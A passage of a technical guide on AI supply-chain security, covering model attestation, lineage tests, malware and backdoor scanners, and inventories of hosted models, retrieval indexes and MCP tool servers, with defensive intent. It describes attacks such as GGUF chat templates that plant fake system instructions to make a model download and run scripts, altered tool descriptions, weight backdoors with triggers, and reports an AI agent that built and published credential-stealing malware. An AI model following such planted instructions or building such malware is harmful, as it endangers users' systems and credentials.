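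Two other systems cover narrower tasks. *Laminator* (2024) uses another Intel technology to produce verifiable statements about a model's properties, including its training and behaviour, which a buyer could use to check some claims in a model card. AICert uses a security chip that records what a computer loads when it starts, and it links the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting weights. It supports fine-tuning in a prepared software container, so it is the closest match to how the help-desk model was made. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that AICert gives only a coarse view of what happens during the training run.

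Hardware-backed evidence still depends on trusting the chip maker and on the chip having no serious flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected environments, and Atlas excludes such attacks from its security claims. The evidence also identifies data only by its hash, so it can show that the fine-tuner used a particular file but not that the conversations in it were genuine.

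### Testing for family resemblance

Most existing models have no attestation, and nobody can create a trustworthy one after training. A statistical lineage test can still provide some evidence of a model's ancestry by measuring its similarity to other models.

The simplest check compares weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model remains much closer to its parent than to a model trained separately. The help-desk company could expand its compressed weights to ordinary numbers and compare them with the published base model. A close match would be strong evidence that one model came from the other, or that both came from the same parent.

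If the weights are unavailable, a tester can send the same prompts to both models and measure how often they give the same answer. Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so the tester has to compare this rate with the usual rate for unrelated models.

A simple comparison of weights can miss a model's parent if long further training has moved the weights far from the parent's, or if someone hiding the model's origin has reordered its internal units, which doesn't change what the model does. Output tests can wrongly link two models that learned from the same data, or a model and another whose answers it learned from. More comparisons also produce more false matches. At a false match rate of 1%, a company that compared its model with 1,000 unrelated ones would get about ten.

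A lineage test therefore suits a specific question, such as whether a fine-tuned model comes from the base model named in its model card. It is much less suitable for discovering an unknown history. It would also miss most of the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced, because those ran through training data rather than from one set of weights to another.

### Refusing unverified models at deployment

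Verification is easy to skip when people are in a hurry, so the company should have software enforce it. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built an example for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a cluster of machines. Before the cluster starts a program that uses a model, a policy tool called Kyverno checks four conditions:

- The model comes from the organisation's internal registry, and the request identifies it by its hash.
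- The operator of the cluster has signed it.
- It has an AIBOM signed with the same key.
- The AIBOM lists a model under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

In one case, the cluster refused a model signed with the trusted key because its AIBOM declared a different licence, GPLv3. Mikhalev tests the policy daily and after every change with seven small programs. The cluster must admit one and refuse the other six, each for the right reason.

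The licence rule passes if at least one model in the AIBOM's component list has an accepted licence. It doesn't examine the `pedigree` field, where the earlier CycloneDX example lists the fine-tune's base model. A fine-tune such as the help-desk model would therefore pass if it were labelled Apache 2.0, even if its parent had a restrictive licence. The company should extend the rule to every ancestor. It also needs a person to check the licences before signing, because the policy doesn't verify the licences listed in the signed AIBOM.

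Mikhalev's cluster has no connection to the internet. On a cluster with internet access, a program could pass the check and then download another model after it starts, so the company would also have to block direct downloads from Hugging Face.

If the assistant runs on a single server, Kubernetes is unnecessary. A start-up command can check the hash and launch the model only if it matches:

```
sha256sum --check approved.sha256 && llama-server -m helpdesk-q4.gguf
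```

Checking a model against its recorded hash protects against accidental changes and simple tampering. An attacker with full control of the server could change the recorded hash too, so the company should keep a copy of the hash elsewhere.

### What the company can and cannot prove

The company should copy the reviewed GGUF file to internal storage, sign it with its own key and let the server load only that copy. The table shows how much the company could then establish about the assistant, assuming neither the fine-tuner nor the uploader provides signatures or attestations.

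| Claim | Best available evidence | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded the approved model | Hash and the company's signature | Little, if the server itself is secure |
| The named uploader published the file | Hugging Face's record of the account | Whether an intruder was using the account |
| The uploader compressed the fine-tune faithfully | An exact rebuild, if the uploader publishes all the inputs | Everything, if the rebuild doesn't match |
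| The fine-tune comes from the named base model | A lineage test | The exact version, and any hidden changes |
| The fine-tuner used the help-desk dataset | The model card | The dataset's version, its contents and whether there was other data |
| The base model's training data matches its description | The developer's statements | Almost everything |
| The hosted model is the one the provider names | The provider's statements | Its identity, since the company has no file to hash |

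The company can improve some of these entries by asking the uploader and the fine-tuner for help. The uploader could publish the missing compression details for the existing file, if they still have them. The fine-tuner could repeat the training on a system such as AICert, which would produce a new model with a better record.

The largest gap is the base model's training data. The developer's signature would confirm who released the weights, and a hardware-backed record of the fine-tuning would confirm which base weights were used, but neither would show what data the base model was trained on. Sharif has proposed a specification to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that would link training data to a model's outputs through signed records. However, it is an individual draft, and the developer would have to create the records during training. If the base model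 is already finished, the company can only ask for the developer's documentation and record in its AIBOM that the training data is unverified.

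## Scanning models and packages for malware and known flaws

The help-desk model could be harmful even if it has a valid signature and a matching hash. Security tools can look for hostile code, known flaws and hidden behaviours, but they do some of these tasks much better than others.

| Question | What the tool examines | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file run hostile code? | Instructions, scripts and templates in the download | Finds most malicious pickle files but raises many false alarms; often misses hostile Python scripts |
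| Does the component have a known flaw? | Its name and version | Well for packages, poorly for models |
| Do the weights hold a hidden behaviour? | The weights or the model's answers | In small experiments only |

The company needs all three answers because a file without code can contain a model trained to misbehave, and a harmless model can run on a library with a serious flaw.

### Hostile code in pickle files

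A pickle scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them and lists the Python functions the file would import. ModelScan checks that list against a denylist of dangerous functions, and Fickling checks it against an allowlist of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines both methods.

These scanners mostly classify functions by name, although many functions are dangerous only in some files. For example, files for YOLO models, a popular family for recognising objects in images, use the general-purpose function `getattr` to rebuild the model. An attacker could use `getattr` too, so a scanner that ignores it may miss an attack, but one that flags it will raise false alarms.

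Qin and colleagues tested the three scanners and their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns leave out files that the scanner could not read, which makes ModelScan's results look better. A company should treat an unreadable file as unchecked, not as clean.

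PickleScan's false-alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary use. The test set includes hundreds of files that Hugging Face had failed to scan and 21 that it had wrongly labelled "unsafe". *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested PickleScan on a different set, where it flagged 16 of 252 harmless files (about 6%) and missed 5 of 84 malicious ones. Fickling's results varied even more. It caught only 2 of those 84 files because it could not parse most of them. A company should therefore test a scanner on its own kinds of files before relying on it.

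Those 21 files were the only ones labelled "unsafe" among 8,859 scanned pickle files from popular, recent repositories, so every "unsafe" label in that sample was a false alarm. Another 2,998 files had the milder label "caution". Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), so a false alarm from one scanner can flag a file.

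DITTO raises fewer false alarms because it examines what the file does with each function. It uses the normal loading software to find the pickle instructions, simulates the risky ones without running them, and has a language model assess the relevant part of the record. This takes about four seconds per file, while the other scanners take a fraction of a second.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them obvious demonstrations that did no damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes, but a perfect score on 92 files is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Attackers may also try to mislead the language model with text in the file. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

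Another approach is to load the model in isolation and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, records the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. It works out which requests came from the model and compares them with 195 attack patterns. It flagged none of the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones.

The 44% miss rate overstates the problem. In 23 cases the file ran but did nothing harmful, such as only printing a message. Four files were broken, and one was harmless despite its label. The other nine are the most worrying. They needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, and an attack that activates only on the company's own server would get past ModelShield in the same way. Running a model in isolation therefore works best as a supplement to reading the file.

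Ali and Case then scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. They describe only two of these as real-world malware. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit, another static scanner, 93%. The comparison probably favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield had found.

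A company can also use a loader that blocks unfamiliar functions. *PickleBall* (2025) describes one that blocked all 84 malicious files in its test set, though according to Ali and Case it also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones. PyTorch has a similar restriction, on by default from version 2.6. The easiest solution for the help-desk company is to choose a version of the model in safetensors or GGUF instead of pickle.

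### Python scripts that come with a model

Even a model in safetensors may need custom Python code to load, and the Transformers library runs that code if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) calls this a critical security concern on several model-sharing platforms, including ModelScope and OpenCSG.

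In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported a campaign that relied on this setting. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories, most of them posing as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by October 28 but contained no model. Its script installed a program that used the victim's server to mine cryptocurrency, and some versions gave the attacker remote access.

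Hugging Face's automatic checks did not catch that repository. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do. The platforms removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, and estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000.

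JFrog found a smaller case on November 24. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model, which stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it and sent them to a Hugging Face repository. The agent tested the malware on its own machine and so published its own API key and database password.

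Five hours later the same account published a second model, with no weights and no pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The case also shows a gap in a common network rule, because a server allowed to connect to Hugging Face to download models can usually upload to it too. Companies should block uploads separately.

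A convincing model page can also hide malware. In May 2026, a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied the real model card almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. An AIBOM generator working from that page would have produced an inventory that looked legitimate.

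The help-desk company should leave `trust_remote_code` off. If it ever needs a model with custom code, a programmer should read the code first and the company should pin that exact revision.

### GGUF files and their chat templates

The assistant's GGUF file contains no pickle instructions, so a pickle scanner has nothing to examine. An attacker can still misuse its chat template, the script that arranges each conversation for the model.

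On November 26, 2026, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title overstates the result, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

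One account, Mir2k, uploaded two models on November 22 and 24 with a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The templates were clean until November 26, when the account replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

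The other account, timdedid, published three identical models. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and had a tool for running commands.

Both attacks would probably have failed against the help-desk assistant. Employees' laptops don't hold the model file that Mir2k's command searches for, and the assistant's only tool opens and changes tickets. But a tampered template is dangerous in a help-desk assistant because employees expect the assistant to tell them what to type.

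ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the registry runs every file through ClamAV, an antivirus program, at each commit. However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the registry's documentation. The assistant's model, with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, takes up at least 4 GB. A file can also lack a warning because its scan is pending or has failed.

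Two checks would have exposed the Malspark files:

1. Extract the template without running it and compare it with the one published by the base model's developer. A reviewer then has to read only the differences, not the whole template. Some differences are honest bug fixes, so each one needs a judgement.
2. Work out from the file's header where the weights end, and compare that position with the end of the file. Apart from padding, nothing should follow the weights.

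Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, checks templates and trailing data, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. It was only two days old when KIberblick advised readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation. The company can also save a reviewed template and make llama.cpp use it in place of the one in the file:

```
llama-server -m helpdesk-q4.gguf --jinja \
  --chat-template-file reviewed-template.jinja
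```

Pinning would have protected a company from Mir2k's new template, but not from the trojan already in the pinned file. A company that updates to new versions has to scan each one, because a clean result from November 24 was out of date two days later.

### Why most alerts are false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Malspark's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Suppose that the five it found were the only bad ones, and that a scanner catches all five but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

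real share of alerts = 5 ÷ (5 + 226,305 × 0.001) = 5 ÷ 231.3 ≈ 2%

The scanner would raise about 226 false alarms and five real ones. The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless repositories flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.002% | 5 | About half |

Ali and Case found similar results in real use. They ran the static scanners on 10,000 of their Hugging Face models and got 565 alerts. They checked each alert by hand and confirmed eight of them (1.4%) as malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

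JFrog advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on Hugging Face. If it eliminated 96% of these 557 false alarms without dropping any correct alerts, about 22 false alarms would remain, and roughly a quarter of the remaining alerts would be correct. That would be a large improvement, but somebody would still have to examine each alert.

False alarms are mainly a problem for registries and companies with thousands of models. The help-desk company has only a handful, so a scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate will probably never raise one there. If an alert appears, the company has time to investigate it properly. It should stop using the file, find out which function or line caused the alert, and look for the same model in a safer format.

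A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a scanner that never raised an alert would be right about more than 99.99% of these repositories. The source of the file can be better evidence. All five Malspark repositories advertised "uncensored" versions of models, and Mir2k was a new account with 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon. Files from sources like these deserve more suspicion than the average upload, even after a clean scan.

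### Matching components with known flaws

Finding a known flaw doesn't require any analysis of the component. The scanner takes the name and version from the inventory and looks them up in a vulnerability database, which lists the affected versions for each flaw. Grype, a free scanner, can do this directly from a CycloneDX file:

```
grype sbom:helpdesk.json
```

CVE-2026-4372, an entry in the public CVE list of software flaws, affects versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x of the Transformers library, according to Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*. A scanner that matches package versions against this entry would flag `pkg:pypi/transformers@5.1.0` but not version 4.55.0. The assistant runs its model with llama.cpp, but the software that builds its document index might well install Transformers as an indirect dependency.

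This flaw also shows why a company can't rely on model scanning alone. An attacker could hide code in a model's configuration file, and the affected versions of Transformers ran it during a normal load. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) explains that this happened even with `trust_remote_code=False`, the setting meant to prevent it. A company that had followed the usual advice was still exposed until it updated the library.

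Matching works for packages because the registry gives each one a unique name and an ordered series of versions. When the maintainer fixes a flaw in one release, everyone can tell which releases came before it. A match doesn't prove that the company is in danger, since its application may never use the flawed function. The database also can't list a flaw or a malicious release that nobody has reported yet. The company should pin the scanner as well, because attackers have compromised one scanner, Trivy.

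Models lack most of these advantages. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a long hash with no visible order, so an advisory can't specify a range such as "all versions before 5.3". People also copy, fine-tune and compress models under new names, and a problem in the base model may or may not survive each step. Often there is no patched version to install. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes techniques and doesn't list affected models for a scanner to match.

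Some services can look up individual models. Socket, a security vendor, accepts a package URL for a Hugging Face repository at an exact revision and returns any malware alerts for it. The company could check its GGUF file this way, using the identifier already in its AIBOM. The result would cover only that revision. An alert about the base model would not automatically appear for the fine-tune, so the company has to look up every ancestor.

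Comparing hashes can reveal exact copies of a file under other names. KIberblick found that a model on Ollama, another model download site, had the same hash as one of Malspark's malicious files. The copy was still available on November 29, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. The company can run the same comparison with the hashes in its AIBOM, though it would miss recompressed copies.

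### Hidden behaviours in the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If an attacker poisoned the help-desk conversations, the assistant might answer normally until someone mentioned a certain product, and then send them to a fake password page. File scanners cannot find the backdoor because it is stored as ordinary numbers in the model's weights. Normal testing will probably miss it too unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

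Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner searches for a backdoor's trigger without knowing it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the method. Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner tries to make the model repeat some. It looks for recurring phrases and tests how the model reacts to each. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

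Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. The scanner also performed worse when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, where the output varies, finding a working trigger in most, but not all, of six such models.

Some newer methods examine only the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The statistic ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are each more than 20 times smaller than the assistant's model. In eight models trained with a penalty against this signal, the trigger no longer came first overall, although it still did in some individual parts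 of the weights. An attacker who knows the method can therefore make it much less reliable.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests whether a language model can do the review. The researchers gave it a one-page summary of the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights and asked it to look for anything suspicious. The backdoors replaced the web addresses in the fine-tuned model's answers. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones.

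If one fine-tune in 1,000 had a backdoor, those rates would mean that about 4% of alerts were real. The true proportion of backdoored fine-tunes is unknown. A more serious problem is that the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 when its instructions described the change of address as intended. A false description in a supplier's AIBOM could therefore mislead a company that gave the AIBOM to the reviewer as background. The reviewer should see the evidence from the weights before the supplier's explanation.

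The method compares a fine-tuned model with its parent, so the company would need an accurate lineage entry and the parent's weights. Compression also changes the weights, which would probably make the comparison harder for the assistant's GGUF file.

Scanners that don't have the parent model can also raise false alarms. During development, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged harmless text from clean GPT-2 and Llama models. Its first test used only eight models, and the paper states that this test does not measure accuracy on new models.

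No current test can certify that the help-desk model has no backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove one, though specialised training has reduced the risk in some experiments. The company can limit the damage by letting the assistant change only tickets and by having separate software reject any link outside approved websites. That filter would block the fake password page even if no one found the trigger.

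### Turning inventory entries into tests

The AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework organises such checks around the contents of an inventory. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that led to the framework. The team began with a detailed AIBOM covering ten categories. When they tried it on the laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many questions required information that the developer had never published or that nobody could verify.

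They concluded that each entry should address a specific threat and, where possible, come with a test. The resulting framework has 41 fields in five categories and marks each field as one a user must, should or may provide. The table shows how some of its checks would apply to entries in an AIBOM.

| Inventory entry | Threat | Test | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Code that runs when the model loads | Let the loader accept only approved formats | Log of blocked files |
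| Hash of each weights file | Changed or damaged weights | Compute the hashes again before loading | Match or mismatch |
| Adapters (small files of extra weights) | A harmful addition to a clean model | Compare checksums with the approved versions | List of differences |
| Training data | Poisoned examples | Measure how probable the model finds selected texts | Share of known poisoned texts detected at a 5% false-alarm rate |

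For the help-desk model, the company would approve the GGUF format and add the template and file-length checks described earlier. The framework's list of threats included instructions hidden in GGUF metadata a year before Malspark found them in real attacks.

Nathanson and colleagues tried AIRS on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. AIRS blocked two easy cases, a file in an unsafe format and a weights file in which they had changed a single byte. The tests for poisoned data are much less certain, and the researchers treat their results as a reason to investigate rather than as certification. AIRS examines only the model, so it would not reveal that the tool server gives the assistant too much power.

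Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 has dedicated fields for much of the evidence that scans produce, so the company can keep each report as a separate file and refer to it in the AIBOM under the G7 element for security test results. The entry should give the scanner's version, the date and the hash of the scanned file. After a warning like Malspark's, staff can tell which models they checked for that kind of attack and which they need to scan again.

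## Recording hosted models, retrieved data and agents' tools

Hashes, signatures and scans work on files that the company holds and that don't change between checks. In the help-desk assistant, however, the AI provider can change the hosted model without notice, staff edit the help pages daily, and the outside firm can add tools to its server at any time. An AIBOM made when the company builds the assistant can name these parts, but its description of them may soon be wrong.

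The table shows what the company could record on December 4, 2026. All the details are invented.

| Component | Entry | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | `example-model-2026-09-14` from Example AI; terms saved on October 1; retirement on September 14, 2027 | The weights, and whether they have changed |
| Document index | 1,000 pages from the company's help site; date of the snapshot; hash of the page list | Whether each page is accurate |
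| Tool server | Run by Example Tickets; version 2.3.1; two tools; hash of their descriptions | The code behind the tools |
| Tool permissions | Open and change tickets; no access to accounts | Little, if the company sets the permissions itself |

### Hosted models

*Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) treats a hosted model as a software dependency with some unusual properties. A customer can pin the model's name but not the computation behind it, so its behaviour can change under the same name. The model also runs on machines the customer cannot see, and the provider retires it on a published schedule.

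Pinning a hosted model to a dated name is still worthwhile. Providers often offer a general name, which points to their current version, and a dated name for one release. If the company requests `example-model`, the assistant may switch to a new model overnight. If the company requests `example-model-2026-09-14`, the assistant should keep the same release until the provider retires it. The provider could still change the filters, hidden instructions or numerical precision used with that release, and the AIBOM would not show the change.

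The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they can't access the file, and for its version if the producer doesn't provide one. Hashing something else, such as the model's name, would only make the field look complete.

Providers edit their terms and model documentation, so a link alone may later lead to a different text. The company should save a dated copy of each document and record its hash. It should also record the model's retirement date, which the G7 list lacks, because the company must switch models by then.

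Testing can reveal some unannounced changes. Soto Valero recommends paired statistical tests before an upgrade, and the same method works on a model that is supposed to be unchanged. The company asks the same 200 questions on two dates and looks only at the answers that changed between right and wrong. Suppose 12 got worse and 3 got better. If the model were the same, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven, with C(a, b) again the number of ways to choose b items from a, is:

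p = 2 × [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1) + C(15, 2) + C(15, 3)] ÷ 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 3.5%

That would justify asking the provider about it, but it is weak evidence on its own. A company that ran the test daily and investigated every result below 5% could expect up to one false alarm every 20 days. The test would also miss changes that its questions don't cover.

### The document index

Friedman and Leiserson want an AIBOM to cover the data a system retrieves as well as the data used to train it. The G7 list is less clear about retrieved data. Its examples of datasets mostly concern training and evaluation, but it mentions databases among a system's components, so the retrieval index can be recorded there.

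A single hash of the index changes with every edit, so it can show that something is different but not what. For data that changes often, Friedman and Leiserson suggest a time-stamped identifier. The company can combine dates with hashes by hashing every page each night:

```
find pages -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z \
  | xargs -0 sha256sum > pages-2026-12-04.txt
sha256sum pages-2026-12-04.txt
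```

The first command writes a list of all the pages and their hashes. The second hashes the whole list, and that single hash goes in the AIBOM. Comparing the lists from two nights shows which pages changed. For 1,000 pages, a year of nightly lists takes about 40 MB.

The company should keep the old lists, because a malicious page may be gone by the time anyone looks for it. If an intruder adds a page with a fake password link on Monday and deletes it on Wednesday, Thursday's list will look normal, but the lists from Monday and Tuesday nights will include the page. A page that existed for only a few hours during the day would not appear in any list, so the help site's edit history is a better record if it has one. The company also needs backups of the pages, since a hash doesn't show what the assistant told employees.

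Many indexes also depend on an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. The embedding model should have its own entry in the AIBOM, and it may be another hosted model.

### Tool servers

The outside firm's ticket server uses MCP, the protocol for linking models to other software. When the assistant connects, the server sends its name and version, then a list of tools with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The assistant passes the descriptions to the model, which uses them to decide which tools to call. Whoever runs the server therefore controls some of the text the model reads. An altered description could include an instruction to copy an employee's personal details into every ticket.

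The server can also change its list of tools while the assistant is running. An agent that accepts the new list automatically may call a tool that nobody at the company has reviewed.

The company can detect such changes by saving the list of tools and computing its hash. This command first sorts the tools and their fields, so that a change of order alone doesn't change the result:

```
jq -S -c '.tools | sort_by(.name)' tools.json | sha256sum
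```

Permissions need a separate entry, particularly because the G7 list leaves out autonomy. The most reliable source for this entry is the access key that the company gives the tool server, not the server's description of its tools. If the key only allows changes to tickets, a new tool for resetting passwords will fail even if the model calls it.

OWASP CycloneDX describes its format as able to represent services as well as software and hardware, so the company can record all three parts in one file:

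```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-04T09:00:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "operations" }]
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "helpdesk-index",
      "name": "helpdesk-pages",
      "version": "2026-12-04",
      "hashes": [{
        "alg": "SHA-256",
        "content": "4444444444444444444444444444444444444444444444444444444444444444"
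      }]
    }
  ],
  "services": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "hosted-model",
      "provider": { "name": "Example AI" },
      "name": "example-model",
      "version": "2026-09-14",
      "x-trust-boundary": true,
      "data": [{
        "flow": "bi-directional",
        "classification": "employee questions and answers"
      }]
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "ticket-tools",
      "provider": { "name": "Example Tickets" },
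      "name": "ticket-server",
      "version": "2.3.1",
      "x-trust-boundary": true,
      "properties": [
        { "name": "example:mcp:tools-sha256",
          "value": "5555555555555555555555555555555555555555555555555555555555555555" },
        { "name": "example:mcp:permissions",
          "value": "open ticket, change ticket" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `x-trust-boundary` field marks a service that takes data outside the company's control. The two MCP entries are custom properties with invented names. OWASP CycloneDX advises organisations to register a namespace for such names.

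The phase `operations` means that the file describes a running system. The equivalent value in SPDX is `runtime`. The G7 examples of this "generation context" stop at "after build", but more specific labels are also allowed.

### A malicious tool server and an altered configuration

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool server that let AI agents send email, was copying every message to its developer. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field. Koi Security described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

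The package was on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded it on September 15, released the malicious version on September 17, and later deleted the package. It had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi Security reported thousands of stolen emails, but the download count is not enough to confirm that.

An AIBOM with the package's name and version would have helped once the attack was public. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. OSV published the entry on September 26, nine days after that version's release. Until then, a company with a complete inventory could still have received no warning. Afterwards, dated copies of the inventory would have shown roughly when the company installed the malicious version, and so which emails the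 package's developer might have copied.

The malicious Postmark MCP server had the same name as a separate project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. An entry that said only "Postmark MCP server" would not have shown which one the company used, so the record also needs the registry and the publisher.

A hash of the tool descriptions would probably not have detected the attack, because the new line was in the code and the description of the tool as sending email could stay the same. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have prevented the attack. A rule against installing releases less than two weeks old would have too, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

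All of this would work less well for the help-desk company, which reaches its ticket server over the network and never holds the package. If the outside firm installed a malicious release, only the firm could match it against OSV. The company should therefore ask the firm for an inventory of the server's software, or at least a commitment to check that software against OSV and report any match.

Researchers at Check Point, another security company, demonstrated a different attack on Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes how an attacker could create a harmless configuration file, wait for the user to approve it, and then replace its contents with a malicious command. Cursor would not ask for approval again. The flaw is CVE-2025-54136.

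A list of approved tools would have looked the same before and after this attack. A hash of the configuration file, taken at approval and checked before each start, would have exposed the change. The company needs to record the version of the server's code and separate hashes of its configuration and tool descriptions, because an attacker can change any one of them without changing the others.

### Inventories made from running systems

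A company can also build an inventory by watching what the assistant uses. There are several places to look, and each leaves something out.

The simplest source is the gateway's log. Every question passes through LiteLLM, so the log can show which model received each one, including any hosted model missing from the AIBOM. It won't include requests from a program that contacts the provider directly, or the assistant's tool calls, which go straight from the local model's software to the ticket server.

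A trace records the steps behind one answer, such as searching the index, calling a model or calling a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that responded. A difference between the two can show that a general model name now points to a new release. However, the provider supplies the name of the model that responded, and the trace doesn't verify it. Developers also have to add tracing to each part of the system they want to record.

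Both methods find only what the assistant used during the period examined. If an agent calls a tool about once a month, at random times, the chance that a week of records shows no call to it is e^(−7/30), or about 79%. A short observation period will therefore often miss rarely used tools, which may include powerful ones such as an account reset.

Few tools turn such observations into an AIBOM. One open-source example is aibom-toolkit, by Radanliev and colleagues, which works alongside a program in its container:

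1. Before the program starts, the toolkit lists the installed packages.
2. While the program runs, the toolkit intercepts the loading of libraries and models.
3. It records each model's architecture, parameter count, settings and file checksum.
4. It looks up the packages in OSV and the US National Vulnerability Database.
5. It hashes the program's outputs and links them to the AIBOM.

This would catch a library that the assistant loads only in certain situations, which a source code scan might miss. But the toolkit identifies a model by its file hash, so it suits the GGUF model much better than the hosted one. Its main test, the cancer-prediction workflow, also did not involve an agent that chooses its own tools.

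Agent registries list an organisation's agents but don't show whether the components inside them are trustworthy, as Hemingway (2026) points out in *AI Supply Chain Integrity*. Many organisations lack even this list. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks, fewer than half of which had a central, tool-based AI inventory.

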